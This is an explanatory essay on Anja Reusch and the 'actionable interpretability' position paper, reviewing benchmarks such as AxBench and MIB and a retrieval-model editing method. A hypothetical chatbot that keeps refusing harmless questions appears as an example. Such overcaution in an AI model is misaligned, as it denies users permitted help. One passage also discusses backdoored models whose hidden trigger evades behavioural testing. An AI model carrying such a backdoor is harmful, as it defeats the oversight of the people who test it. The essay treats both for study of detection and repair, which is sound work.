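# Anja Reusch on making interpretability research actionable

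## What does Anja Reusch mean by actionable interpretability?

Anja Reusch, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, works on interpretability, studying what happens inside language models and search models when they produce an output. Reusch and eleven co-authors argue that the field should judge its work partly by whether it helps people build better models or make better decisions about them. They call work that does this actionable.

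Reusch came to interpretability from research on search. According to her talk slides, *Interpretability of Generative Information Retrieval*, she studied at TU Dresden, wrote her doctorate on retrieving mathematical documents, and then joined Yonatan Belinkov's language-processing group at the Technion as a postdoctoral researcher. The Azrieli Foundation's profile *Anja Reusch* describes the goal of her research as faster and more efficient search. Her slides list two tasks: finding out how a certain type of search model works, and developing a method for editing it so that its owner can add or delete documents without retraining it. This is a small example of her larger argument, because the explanation is meant to make the edit possible.

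Very little of the general argument is Reusch's alone, though. Its main statement is *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, which defends a view instead of reporting an experiment. Hadas Orgad, of Harvard's Kempner Institute, is the first author. Reusch is listed sixth of twelve authors and is one of nine marked as equal contributors. The paper does not credit passages to individual authors, so its definition and arguments belong to the group.

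### Looking inside a model

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers. It learns its weights in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values it computes while turning a particular input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody chose them by hand, so even its developers can't tell just by looking at them why it gave a particular answer.

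Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies a network's internal computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the area, describes it as reverse engineering those computations into algorithms and concepts that a person can follow. Reusch co-wrote one such study, on how language models do arithmetic. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes the models' approach as a "bag of heuristics", something between memorised sums and a general method.

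Four techniques come up again and again in the discussion.

*Activation patching* tests whether an output depends on a given part of the model. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two medical notes that are identical except for the patient's sex. She then copies the activations of a single component from the first run into the second. If the prediction moves towards that of the first run, the component carries information about the patient's sex and the model uses it. Orgad and colleagues mention using this method to find out whether a model relies too much on demographic details in clinical predictions.

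*Steering* means deliberately changing a model's activations while it runs. The researcher finds an activation pattern associated with a trait, such as truthfulness, and strengthens or weakens it. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops intervening.

*Model editing* changes selected weights instead, in order to correct a fact or remove a behaviour without retraining the whole model. The change lasts.

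Another problem is that a single activation value rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. To address this, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller tool that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They hope each feature will stand for something nameable, like a language or a topic.

Patching and sparse autoencoders mostly help people understand a model, while steering and editing change what it does. But a researcher can also steer a model just to confirm a theory about it, which benefits only other interpretability researchers. The definition of "actionable" therefore depends on who benefits from the work.

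### When a finding counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call a piece of interpretability work actionable if it yields insights about an AI model that inform or guide actions "toward non-interpretability objectives". The work can be a method, an analysis or a benchmark. An action is a decision that a human makes in response to the insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise".

Under that last condition, a finding must change what someone does. Suppose a company hears from users that its chatbot keeps refusing harmless questions, and its engineers plan to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. Meanwhile, a researcher finds the internal feature behind the refusals. If the engineers fine-tune the model as planned, the finding may be true and interesting, but it has not led to any action in the paper's sense. It would have led to action if they had chosen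 different training examples because of it or suppressed the feature directly.

The condition is a good one because it stops people from claiming practical relevance by pointing to a related improvement without showing that the finding led to it. It is also hard to check, because usually nobody knows what the engineers would have done without the finding. Comparing the new method with a simpler baseline, such as prompting, helps somewhat, but it measures how well the method works rather than whether the finding changed what the team did. A finding can change what a team does and still leave the team worse off than a well-written prompt would have.

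The definition doesn't require the action to succeed. Orgad and colleagues write only that actions "ideally" lead to improvements, such as better performance, better-calibrated trust and improved safety. The action doesn't have to change the model either. They list several groups who might act on a finding, from developers who choose training data to auditors who enforce a rule. A doctor who learns when to overrule a diagnostic system has taken an action without changing the system.

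"Actionable" has an older use in research on algorithmic recourse, where an explanation is actionable if the person affected by a decision can learn from it what to change to get a different result. A rejected loan applicant, for example, learns that a higher income would have secured the loan. Orgad and colleagues keep the emphasis on human decisions but extend it to the people who build, run and regulate models.

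*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the authors' companion web page to the paper, uses a looser definition. It counts work as actionable if someone *can* do something useful with the finding, and doesn't require that the finding actually changed a decision. The paper is not quite consistent about this requirement either, because it later treats actionability as a matter of degree and gives some credit to proposals that nobody has tried yet. The graded version is the one a reviewer could use in practice.

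### Concreteness and validation

The grading has two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a piece of work specifies the action it recommends. It ranges from no recommendation, or a remark that the results "could inform safety research", to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action is useful. It ranges from an untested guess to systematic evidence of an outcome that matters outside interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues describe three regions of the space these scales form.

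Their example of work low on both is a 2021 study by Mor Geva, who is also the last author of the position paper, and her colleagues. Geva's team proposed that a language model's MLPs, the layers that process each position in a text separately, work like a memory made of keys and values. In their account, some weights detect a pattern in the input, and others supply what the model should add to its output in response. They recommended no specific action, but their study gave other people an idea of where in a model to look for stored knowledge.

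Work with high concreteness and low validation proposes a definite action without testing whether it helps. The paper's examples include methods for verifying scientific models, so that scientists have grounds to trust the predictions. Such a method can include full instructions and still leave open whether scientists who followed them would trust the right predictions more often.

Model editing is the main case where both are high. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues built on the view that MLPs act as a memory, and changed individual facts in a language model by editing selected weights. The recommended action is exact, and they could measure whether the edited model gave the new fact.

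The first and last examples are therefore two stages of one line of research, carried out by different teams. Geva's study would have scored near the bottom in 2021, but the editing work started from it, so a study with a low score can still lead to actionable work. The authors make the same point and call this sort of exploratory work "imperative" for the field.

They describe no work with low concreteness and high validation, and it is hard to see what would qualify, since a paper has to specify an action before anyone can test it. The two scales are therefore less independent than they look. The companion guide places most existing interpretability work low on both.

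### Two workshops and a paper

The position grew out of a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 19 July 2025. In the call for papers (Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, 2025), the organisers asked for practical applications to problems such as hallucination and bias, comparisons between interpretability methods and alternatives like prompting, and model designs that draw on interpretability findings. To their credit, they also invited papers that "question whether actionability should be a goal of interpretability research".

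ICML's published programme lists four invited speakers: Been Kim, Sarah Schwettmann, Byron Wallace and Eric Wong. Wallace's talk was titled "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?" Topics of the shorter talks included probes that detect high-stakes conversations from a model's activations and, in Emma Bortz's *Actionable Interpretability with NDIF and NNsight* (2025), software for working with the internals of large models. The programme lists Reusch as one of the 23 presenters of a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods. The day ended with a panel of Fazl Barez, Naomi Saphra, Samuel Marks and Kyle Lo. One attendee's essay, *Is interpretability for control or for science*, describes someone asking the panel how to interest other fields in interpretability, given that outsiders often don't find it very useful.

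The paper followed within months and acknowledges that its framing draws partly on discussions at the workshop. The author list also shows the connection. Wallace, Wong, Barez and Saphra all became co-authors, and seven more of the twelve, including Reusch, are the organisers of the second workshop. The remaining author, Isabelle Lee, belongs to neither group.

A laboratory's publication list includes the paper as a January 2026 preprint titled *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*. By February the authors had renamed the paper and given its old title to the companion web page. Another version came out in May. ICML 2026 lists the paper as *Position: Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, using the prefix it gives to papers that argue a position.

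The second workshop was scheduled for 9 October 2026 at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco. The home page of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) announced on 13 May that COLM had accepted it, and lists Reusch as one of seven organisers. Klinger (2026), in *Conference Report*, describes the conference as a sold-out meeting in early October with 3,000 people and separate workshop days, so the workshop very likely took place too. However, its home page gives only the aim, the date and the organisers, with no speakers or talks, so the paper remains the fullest statement of the view.

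Other people were moving in the same direction. Belinkov, who supervises Reusch but is not an author of the paper, used the phrase in the title of a talk in November 2025. In spring 2026 Wallace's university, Northeastern, offered a seminar called *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) on how to make these methods useful in practice. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for another meeting at ICML, describes a debate in the field between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it had shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety within about 18 months. Reusch and her co-authors, twelve people in all, contributed a definition and a proposal for how to evaluate the work, but they did not start the trend.

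### What the authors do not ask for

Orgad and colleagues write in the paper's introduction and conclusion that purely exploratory work has value and that not every interpretability study must produce something actionable at once. They also say they don't disagree with the case for curiosity-driven research that David Bau of Northeastern University made in a 2025 essay. They want the field to use actionability as a "yardstick", and to keep track of what its insights make possible as well as what they explain.

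They also have a reason for this besides usefulness, which is that acting on an explanation helps test whether it is true. An explanation can be an artefact of the method of analysis and play no part in how the model really works. If a researcher believes that certain weights store a fact, and changing those weights changes the fact and little else, the belief has passed a test that it could have failed. This seems right, but an edit can also work for reasons other than the one the researcher had in mind.

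These reassurances are in some tension with the paper's main claim. The abstract describes actionability as a "core objective" of interpretability research, and the conclusion proposes it as a core evaluation criterion. Reviewers who took that literally would have to decide how to treat the next study like Geva's, which recommends no action and may or may not lead to one. The paper clearly supports continuing such studies, but it leaves reviewers to decide how much a low actionability score should count against them.

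## Why do Reusch and her co-authors think the field falls short, and what tests do they propose?

Reviewers don't normally ask whether an interpretability paper is actionable, and Orgad and colleagues think this is the main thing holding the field back. They write that the field lacks "not new methods, but evaluation criteria", though some of the evidence they cite suggests that it lacks new methods too.

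### Three barriers

The authors sort the field's problems into incentives, methods and deployment.

They complain that the field's incentives let a researcher publish an interpretability paper because its method is new, without showing that anyone could use it. If she spends months on an application, reviewers may dismiss the work as "merely engineering". The authors give no data on how often this happens. They contrast interpretability with the rest of machine learning, where a new method usually has to beat older ones on an agreed benchmark, so people quickly find out whether it works.

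Reusch and her co-authors also have specific complaints about methods. Many papers never explain how to use the results. Researchers often study small models on artificial tasks, such as predicting a single next word, while people use models to write whole pages. Researchers also seldom check whether prompting or fine-tuning would have worked better.

Interpretability methods are hard to deploy because they require specialised software and detailed knowledge of a model's internals, so most engineers choose something simpler. Most methods also need direct access to weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models usually keep private.

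Orgad and colleagues say that these barriers reinforce one another. They give the cycle only one sentence, but its steps are easy to infer. Reviewers don't ask for practical tests, so researchers don't run them. Engineers then have no evidence that the methods work and don't adopt them. As a result, nobody learns which methods fail in real use, and reviewers have no record of success to justify a higher standard.

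Better reviewing would not give outside researchers access to closed models, though. Worries about the safety of the most capable models are a large part of the motivation for interpretability, but mostly only the developers can examine those models. The authors mention that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. Other researchers have to rely on the developer's account, or work on smaller open models and hope that the results carry over.

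The authors also report that 21.8% of submissions to their own 2025 workshop were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This is very weak evidence that the field falls short. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, the figure would require objections in only about 8% of reviews. The people who submitted had chosen a workshop about actionability, so they weren't typical of the field, and the authors give no figure from another meeting for comparison.

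### How other researchers use the findings

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence. Two of the team, Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, later co-wrote the position paper. The team collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, plus the papers these cite and the papers that cite them, 185,384 in all. The team also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners and sorted several hundred influential papers by theme.

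Many of their findings are good news for the field. Interpretability and analysis papers get more citations from outside their area than from inside it. Among respondents who don't work on interpretability, 60% said it gives them research ideas and 65% said it changes how they think about what models can do. Of the papers outside the field that drew heavily on one of its ten most-cited papers, over a third proposed a new method. Mosbach and colleagues call these "concrete counterexamples" to the claim that the field doesn't influence how people improve models.

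Papers cite even the most influential interpretability work mainly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Most survey respondents thought that progress in language processing would have been possible but slower without interpretability research. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than the others did.

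Orgad and colleagues summarise this impact as "predominantly conceptual". That fairly describes the typical citation, but it leaves out the new methods. It is also hard to say whether 28 out of 50 is a bad result, because the other 22 did draw heavily on interpretability work, and Mosbach and colleagues don't give the same count for another field, such as machine translation.

The study has two limitations. Its category is broad enough to include datasets for measuring stereotypes, so some of the new methods did not draw on any work that looks inside a model. It also starts from two conferences, so it misses much of mechanistic interpretability, which often appears at other conferences or on blogs. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from the field, the most common answer, from a quarter of those who replied, was a unified, big-picture understanding, followed by usefulness,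 better models and actionability.

### Steering against prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of comparison that the position paper asks for. They tried to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction. They used two open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and sampled 500 concepts for each of the four layers they tested. A separate language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

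| Method | What it changes | Mean steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained module | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
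| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one of its features | 0.165 |

The sparse autoencoder average of 0.165 means that at least five in six steered answers scored zero on one or more of the three measures, because an answer with no zeros scores at least 1 overall. Prompting also had a bigger lead on the larger model.

Still, the table's results are mixed for interpretability. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, but Orgad and colleagues say interpretability findings inspired the family of methods it belongs to. Methods that read activations also did well at recognising a concept in a text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, difference in means scored 0.942, prompting 0.929 and sparse autoencoders 0.695. Also, it is easy to get a model to mention a bridge by prompting it. The benchmark doesn't cover cases where a user tries to talk the model out of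 its instructions, which are one reason people want an alternative to prompting.

Sparse autoencoders did somewhat better in a later study. Wu and colleagues had used automatically written labels for what each feature stands for, and they acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the low score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them with the topic tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. With tags from several of the sites, steering the larger Gemma model came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still did better.

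I don't think this shows that steering matches fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study instead of running LoRA on their new topics. They reran prompting, and its score rose too, which suggests that the new topics were easier. They also kept only the best matches. This shows that some features steer well, but an engineer who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it. They describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in production.

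AxBench weakens the claim that the field lacks criteria and not methods, because it supplied a clear criterion and most existing methods did badly on it. In partial support of the claim, the benchmark also led to improvements. Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1 alongside it, and Jørgensen and Hansen were responding to it.

### What a better MIB score shows

Orgad and colleagues cite a second benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), as progress, and Reusch is a co-author of it. *MIB* compares methods for finding where in a model a computation happens. It uses four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tasks such as two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions.

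One half of the benchmark is about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them. To test one, Mueller and colleagues leave the circuit alone and use activation patching to overwrite everything outside it with values from a contrasting input. Let *m* be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the contrasting one. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is then

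*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component overwritten. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference, and 0 means that it recovers none of it. Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of their two scores is the average distance between *f* and 1, so lower is better. Circuits chosen at random score around 0.7. The best method overall, a fast approximation to activation patching, scores 0.04 or less on a simple task about which person in a sentence receives an object.

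The other half is about variables, the intermediate quantities a model might compute on the way to an answer. Adding 17 and 25, for example, means carrying a one. Suppose a method picks out certain activations as the place where the model stores the carry. Mueller and colleagues replace those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If they do store the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The best method produced the expected answer 54% of the time on one model, averaged over layers, and did no better than chance on another. The models may not have a carry variable, which would fit the "bag of heuristics" that Reusch and her colleagues found in their arithmetic study. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's ordinary activation values.

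These are good tests of whether an explanation is true, but they don't show that it is useful. Mueller and colleagues say that the benchmark ranks methods "regardless of downstream application". It compares interpretability methods only with one another, a practice that Orgad and colleagues criticise as "grading on a curve". The variable tests also leave out all of the model's wrong answers, which are the ones an engineer most wants explained.

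A higher score may not even mean a better explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit half and one the variable half. Reusch was on one of the circuit teams, whose entry is *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). Her team noticed that some connections seem to help on one example and hurt on the next, and dropped the unstable ones. This gave some of the best distance scores in the competition, but it did much worse on multiple-choice questions with the largest model, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for the best existing method. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

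The team in the variable half improved on the earlier results with more flexible, non-linear tools. Arad and colleagues warn that such tools can find a variable that the model doesn't use.

### Where the authors expect the most from interpretability

Orgad and colleagues name five areas in which knowing why a model behaves as it does should be a particular advantage:

- faults that persist as models grow, such as bias and hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true
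- alignment, or making sure that a model's goals match what people want
- "surgical" repairs that fix one behaviour without retraining
- the design of new models, which now proceeds largely by trial and error
- explanations in terms that professionals use, so that a radiologist learns whether a diagnosis rests on relevant clinical signs and not just which pixels mattered

These are mostly predictions. The authors concede, for instance, that surgical repairs are "not yet fully practical".

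Their boldest claim is that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability" because it concerns what a model optimises for. The core of this argument is sound, since testers can only try a limited number of inputs. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, can behave exactly like a model without one in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

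But this shows only that testing behaviour isn't enough, not that looking inside would settle the question. Orgad and colleagues' own evidence suggests that at present it wouldn't. They cite a competition in which interpretability tools helped people find backdoors planted in image-recognition models. The detection rate was 49%, which beat the alternative method but missed about half. When discussing regulation, they also describe verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for open models.

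The word "fully" also matters, because if nothing can fully establish alignment, the practical question is how much confidence each method adds for the effort it takes. Behavioural tests, monitoring and limits on what a model may do all add some. The claim is a reasonable argument for including interpretability among these methods, but a much weaker one for expecting it to be decisive.

### The proposed tests

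Reusch and her co-authors propose different tests for different kinds of action. If the action changes a model, the main test is whether it beats a simpler baseline. They ask, for example, whether steering with a sparse autoencoder makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a targeted prompt or a small LoRA update would.

They add three tests for such changes. Faithfulness means that the parts named in an explanation actually cause the behaviour being explained. If a researcher claims to have found the component that compares two items when a model sorts a list, she should be able to swap those items in the output by intervening on it. Generalisation means that the finding holds for other inputs, training runs and models without anyone rediscovering it. Specificity means that the change affects nothing else, so that adjusting a component for the tone of a review doesn't alter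 the facts in it.

When a person is deciding whether to rely on a model, the authors want to know whether explanations help people do the task better or faster. Testing this usually takes experiments with human subjects, and they note that earlier work found no reliable benefit. Users also have to understand the explanation, which is separate from whether it is correct. One way to check understanding is to compare explanations with concepts that specialists already use, such as clinical scoring systems. Explanations should also be reliable, meaning they change little when the input changes slightly.

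For regulators, the test is whether a method makes oversight feasible. It might support a safety audit, or make monitoring cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing a model's deployment. Non-experts must also be able to follow the method. This is the vaguest of the tests, and the authors don't suggest how to measure it.

They say that all these criteria share the principle of "interacting with the world beyond the field of interpretability", but a researcher can establish faithfulness without helping anyone outside the field, as MIB shows. I still think faithfulness belongs on the list, because an edit that works for the wrong reason may fail on the next model. The authors don't say what counts as passing each test or how to weigh one test against another, for instance when a paper's explanation is faithful but its method works less well than a prompt.

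### Medical answers and the checklist

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* ends with a six-step checklist for researchers. The paper illustrates the first step with a model that hallucinates when people ask it medical questions. The rest of the example below is invented but follows the checklist.

1. **Define a clear goal.** The researcher doesn't set out to "analyze attention patterns". She asks why the model makes up answers to medical questions, and whether knowing this can reduce how often it happens.
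2. **Identify the audience.** She chooses the engineers who run a hospital's question-answering service. They need to know which answers to hold back. A doctor would need something else, such as the reason a particular answer is doubtful.
3. **Propose a concrete action.** Suppose she finds an activation pattern that tends to appear when the model is inventing a drug dose. She recommends sending any question that triggers it to a pharmacist, and supplies the code.
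4. **Validate it.** She builds the system and counts how many false answers still get through, and how many good ones it holds back.
5. **Use realistic settings.** She tests real patients' questions and full written answers, on the model that the hospital uses. If that is a closed model which the hospital can reach only over the internet, she can't read its activations and the project stops here.
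6. **Apply the success criteria.** She compares her detector with simpler options, tries it on other models and kinds of question, checks that the service still answers ordinary questions well, and asks the pharmacists whether the warnings make sense to them.

The comparison in the last step can show that a detector with impressive results is still not the best choice. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The detector holds back 150 answers, 70 of them wrong, so the number of false answers reaching patients falls from 100 to 30. If an instruction telling the model to admit when it is unsure also holds back 150 answers, but 75 of those are wrong, the hospital should use the instruction.

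## Which interpretability findings, Reusch's own among them, have led to practical uses?

In her talk slides, Reusch states the goal of her research as "Edit the corpus without re-training the model", where the corpus is the collection of documents that a search system covers. She and Belinkov have published an account of how one type of search model works, and a different group has since built an editing method that draws on it. Her research is a useful test of the position paper's argument because readers can trace one finding from analysis to use and ask how much the use depended on it.

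### Why it is hard to add a document

Most search systems keep an index outside the model. In dense retrieval, for example, a model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the system compares the stored lists with one made from the query. The owner can add a document by computing its list, or delete one by removing its list, without changing the model.

Generative retrieval has no such index. The model reads a query such as "who wrote harry potter" and outputs the identifier of a document that answers it. Developers train it on two tasks: producing a document's identifier from its text, and producing the identifier from a query. The model's knowledge of which identifier belongs to which document is in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned.

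The model has trouble retrieving a new document because it has never learned to produce that document's identifier. In *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well DSI, an early generative retrieval model, retrieves documents added after training. It ranked the right document first for 66% of queries about old documents and 7% of queries about new ones.

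The owner can retrain the model on old and new documents together, which works but takes a lot of compute. Training on the new documents alone takes less, but it changes weights that the old documents also depend on, so the model gets worse at finding the old documents. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A bigger collection is also harder to search, so Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026), in *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, tested whether the weight changes were to blame. They left the weights unchanged and only added the new identifiers to the outputs the model was allowed to produce. Retrieval of old documents got only slightly worse, so most of the damage comes from changing the weights.

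A list of allowed outputs also makes it easy to delete a document, since the owner can remove its identifier from the list and the model can no longer return it. But the weights would still hold whatever the model had learned about the document, which could matter if the owner had to delete the document for privacy reasons.

### Where the model keeps its documents

In *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, Reusch and Belinkov (2025) trained five search models from the language model T5-large. Its encoder processes the query, and its 24-layer decoder produces the output. Each document's identifier was a single token.

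They first wanted to know which half of the model identifies the document. They trained one model on 10,000 documents and four others on the same set with a different ten left out each time. Then they attached each of the four encoders to the full model's decoder and entered queries for the ten missing documents. The combined models ranked seven or eight of the ten documents first, although they should have failed if the encoder identified the document.

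Next they used T5's original encoder, which had not been trained for retrieval. On queries the full model had answered correctly, the average rank of the right document was 21.66. The average makes the result look worse than it was, because most documents still ranked first and a few fell below 1,000th place. The first test covers only forty documents, but the second covers every query the model had got right, and both point to the decoder.

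Reusch and Belinkov found three stages in the decoder's processing. They knocked out one kind of component at a time across a group of layers and counted how many correct answers the model lost. Each layer has an MLP, a cross-attention component that brings in information from the encoder, and a self-attention component that moves information between positions in the decoder's own sequence.

In the *priming* stage (layers 0–6), the MLPs prepare the decoder's activations for later layers. When Reusch and Belinkov set the output of these MLPs to zero in the 10,000-document model, the model lost 93% of its correct answers. When they instead replaced the output with its average over many queries, the model lost less than 1%. So the later layers need this output, but it hardly depends on the query.

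In the *bridging* stage (layers 7–17), cross-attention carries the query's meaning into the decoder. For the query "who wrote the harry potter books", one part of the cross-attention produced activations close to the words "books" and "authors". Activations close to any document's identifier were very rare.

In the *interaction* stage (layers 18–23), the MLPs use this information to promote the right identifier. When their output was replaced with its average, the 10,000-document model lost 48% of its correct answers. The model trained on the full Natural Questions dataset, from which the smaller collection was drawn, lost 71%.

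The most important result for editing is that the models lost 74% to 93% of their correct answers when MLPs from the original T5 replaced their own in layers 18–23. They lost 5% to 15% after the same swap in either of the earlier stages. Retrieval training evidently changed the late MLPs most, so they are a reasonable place to start for someone who wants to change which documents the model returns.

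Reusch and Belinkov suggest two practical uses for their findings: training only the parts of the model that need to change, and skipping parts that contribute little so that the model answers faster. They showed that a version with only about a third of its components active ranked a correct result first 78% to 94% as often as the full model, but they didn't measure whether either suggestion saves time. On the position paper's two scales, the study has moderate concreteness and low validation.

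### An editing method from another group

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Shandong University, Baidu and two Dutch universities, call their editing method DOME. They cite the three stages and borrow the technique of replacing a component's output with its average. They identify every document, including new ones, by a sequence of several tokens from the same small vocabulary.

They first looked at why a model fails on new documents. The encoder placed new documents close to old ones on related subjects, which suggests it handled their content well. The decoder got each token of a new identifier right only about 40% of the time, and a single wrong token leads to the wrong document. So they decided to change only the decoder, in three steps.

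To find the layers to edit, Zhang and colleagues first replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the right token. They chose the MLPs in layers 14–18.

The second step works out what those MLPs should produce. For each new document, a separate model writes questions that it would answer. DOME then searches for a small vector, called an edit vector, that makes the decoder produce the correct next token when added to the MLP output in layer 18. Because the vocabulary is small, many different questions share the same next token, and their edit vectors are almost identical. Zhang and colleagues argue that this similarity stops the model from learning a precise response to each question. They therefore start with a target that mixes the correct token with the model's original prediction, which differs from question to question.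 The weight on the correct token rises from 0.3 to 1 over 50 steps.

The third step turns the edit vectors into a lasting change to the weights. The last operation in an MLP multiplies a vector of internal activations, called a key, by a weight matrix *W*. Let *K*₁ hold the keys for the new questions, *V*₁ the outputs that DOME wants for them, and *K*₀ the keys for a sample of old questions. DOME looks for the change Δ that minimises

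‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖Δ*K*₀‖²

The first term measures how far the new questions are from their targets, and the second measures how much the outputs for old questions move. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points that don't quite lie on one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (*V*₁ − *WK*₁) *K*₁ᵀ (*K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The compromise is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose that *W* is 4 and the new key is 1, so the MLP outputs 4, but DOME's target is 10. If the old key is 0, then Δ = 6 × 1 / (1 + 0) = 6. The new output is 10 as intended, and the old output doesn't change. If the old key is also 1, then Δ = 6 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 3. Both outputs become 7, which is only half of the intended change for the new key and an unwanted change for the old one, whose output should have stayed at 4. No Δ could meet both goals, because the MLP receives the same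 input for both. In a real model the keys are long vectors, and an edit does little harm if the new keys point in different directions from the old ones.

DOME spreads the required change across layers. It makes a fifth of the change at layer 14, recomputes the activations, and makes a larger share of the remaining change at each later layer.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues held back 10% of the documents in Natural Questions and added them after training. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right document came first.

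| Method | Old documents (%) | New documents (%) | Seconds per new document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new documents only | 54.4 | 66.0 | 3.42 |
| DSI++ | 67.4 | 67.4 | 3.54 |
| ROME | 28.5 | 20.1 | 20.23 |
| MEMIT | 65.4 | 60.9 | 12.62 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 61.6 | 12.12 |
| DOME | 69.2 | 68.6 | 2.14 |

DSI++ is a form of further training that includes old queries to limit forgetting. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods that other researchers developed for editing facts in language models. DOME caused almost no forgetting compared with the model's score of 69.6% on old documents before any update. Full retraining reached 69.3% on new documents.

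DOME is clearly better than the other editing methods, but it leads DSI++ by less than two percentage points on either set of documents, though it takes about 40% less time. Zhang and colleagues also tested DPR, a dense retrieval system, which ranked the right new document first for 64.7% of queries without any update to the model. DPR placed the right document in the first ten results for 87.1% of queries, and DOME did so for 88.0%. An owner who mainly wants to add documents with little computation could use a conventional system and lose very little accuracy.

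The experiments also cover only added documents. Reusch's slides list deleting and changing documents as well, and DOME hasn't been shown to do either.

### What DOME took from the earlier study

DOME uses Reusch and Belinkov's general account, in which MLPs in the decoder turn a query's meaning into an identifier, and chooses layers with their kind of patching. It doesn't use their layer numbers. Of the five layers that Zhang and colleagues edited, four are in Reusch and Belinkov's bridging stage and only layer 18 is in their interaction stage.

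When Zhang and colleagues edited layers 11–15 instead of layers 14–18, the right new document came first for 65.9% of queries rather than 68.6%. Editing layers 18–22, which are all in the interaction stage, gave the worst of the three results, at 53.6%. A team relying only on the 2025 study would have edited these layers.

Part of the reason may be that Reusch and Belinkov studied only single-token identifiers. They warned that other models might work differently, and noticed that the priming stage seemed to last longer in models trained on larger collections. In her slides, Reusch reports early results on identifiers with several tokens, where cross-attention and MLPs do much the same jobs but self-attention becomes important. She and Belinkov could remove self-attention from the single-token models with little loss, because the decoder had no earlier tokens to attend to. With several tokens,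 self-attention carries information about both the query and the part of the identifier that the model has already produced. Zhang and colleagues also found that self-attention made almost no difference to the first token but a noticeable difference to later ones.

However, the identifiers can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues patched their own multi-token model, the final MLPs were among the most important components, yet editing layers 18–22 worked badly. A component can be essential to an output without being the best place to change it, which challenges the idea that engineers who find where a model does something also know where to repair it. Patching narrowed the search, but the team still needed an editing experiment to choose where to edit.

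Zhang and colleagues restricted all the editing methods to the same layers, so where DOME edits doesn't explain its lead. Its second step is a more likely cause. When they aimed for the correct token from the start, DOME's result on new documents fell from 68.6% to 64.6%, which removes about half of its lead over AlphaEdit and MEMIT.

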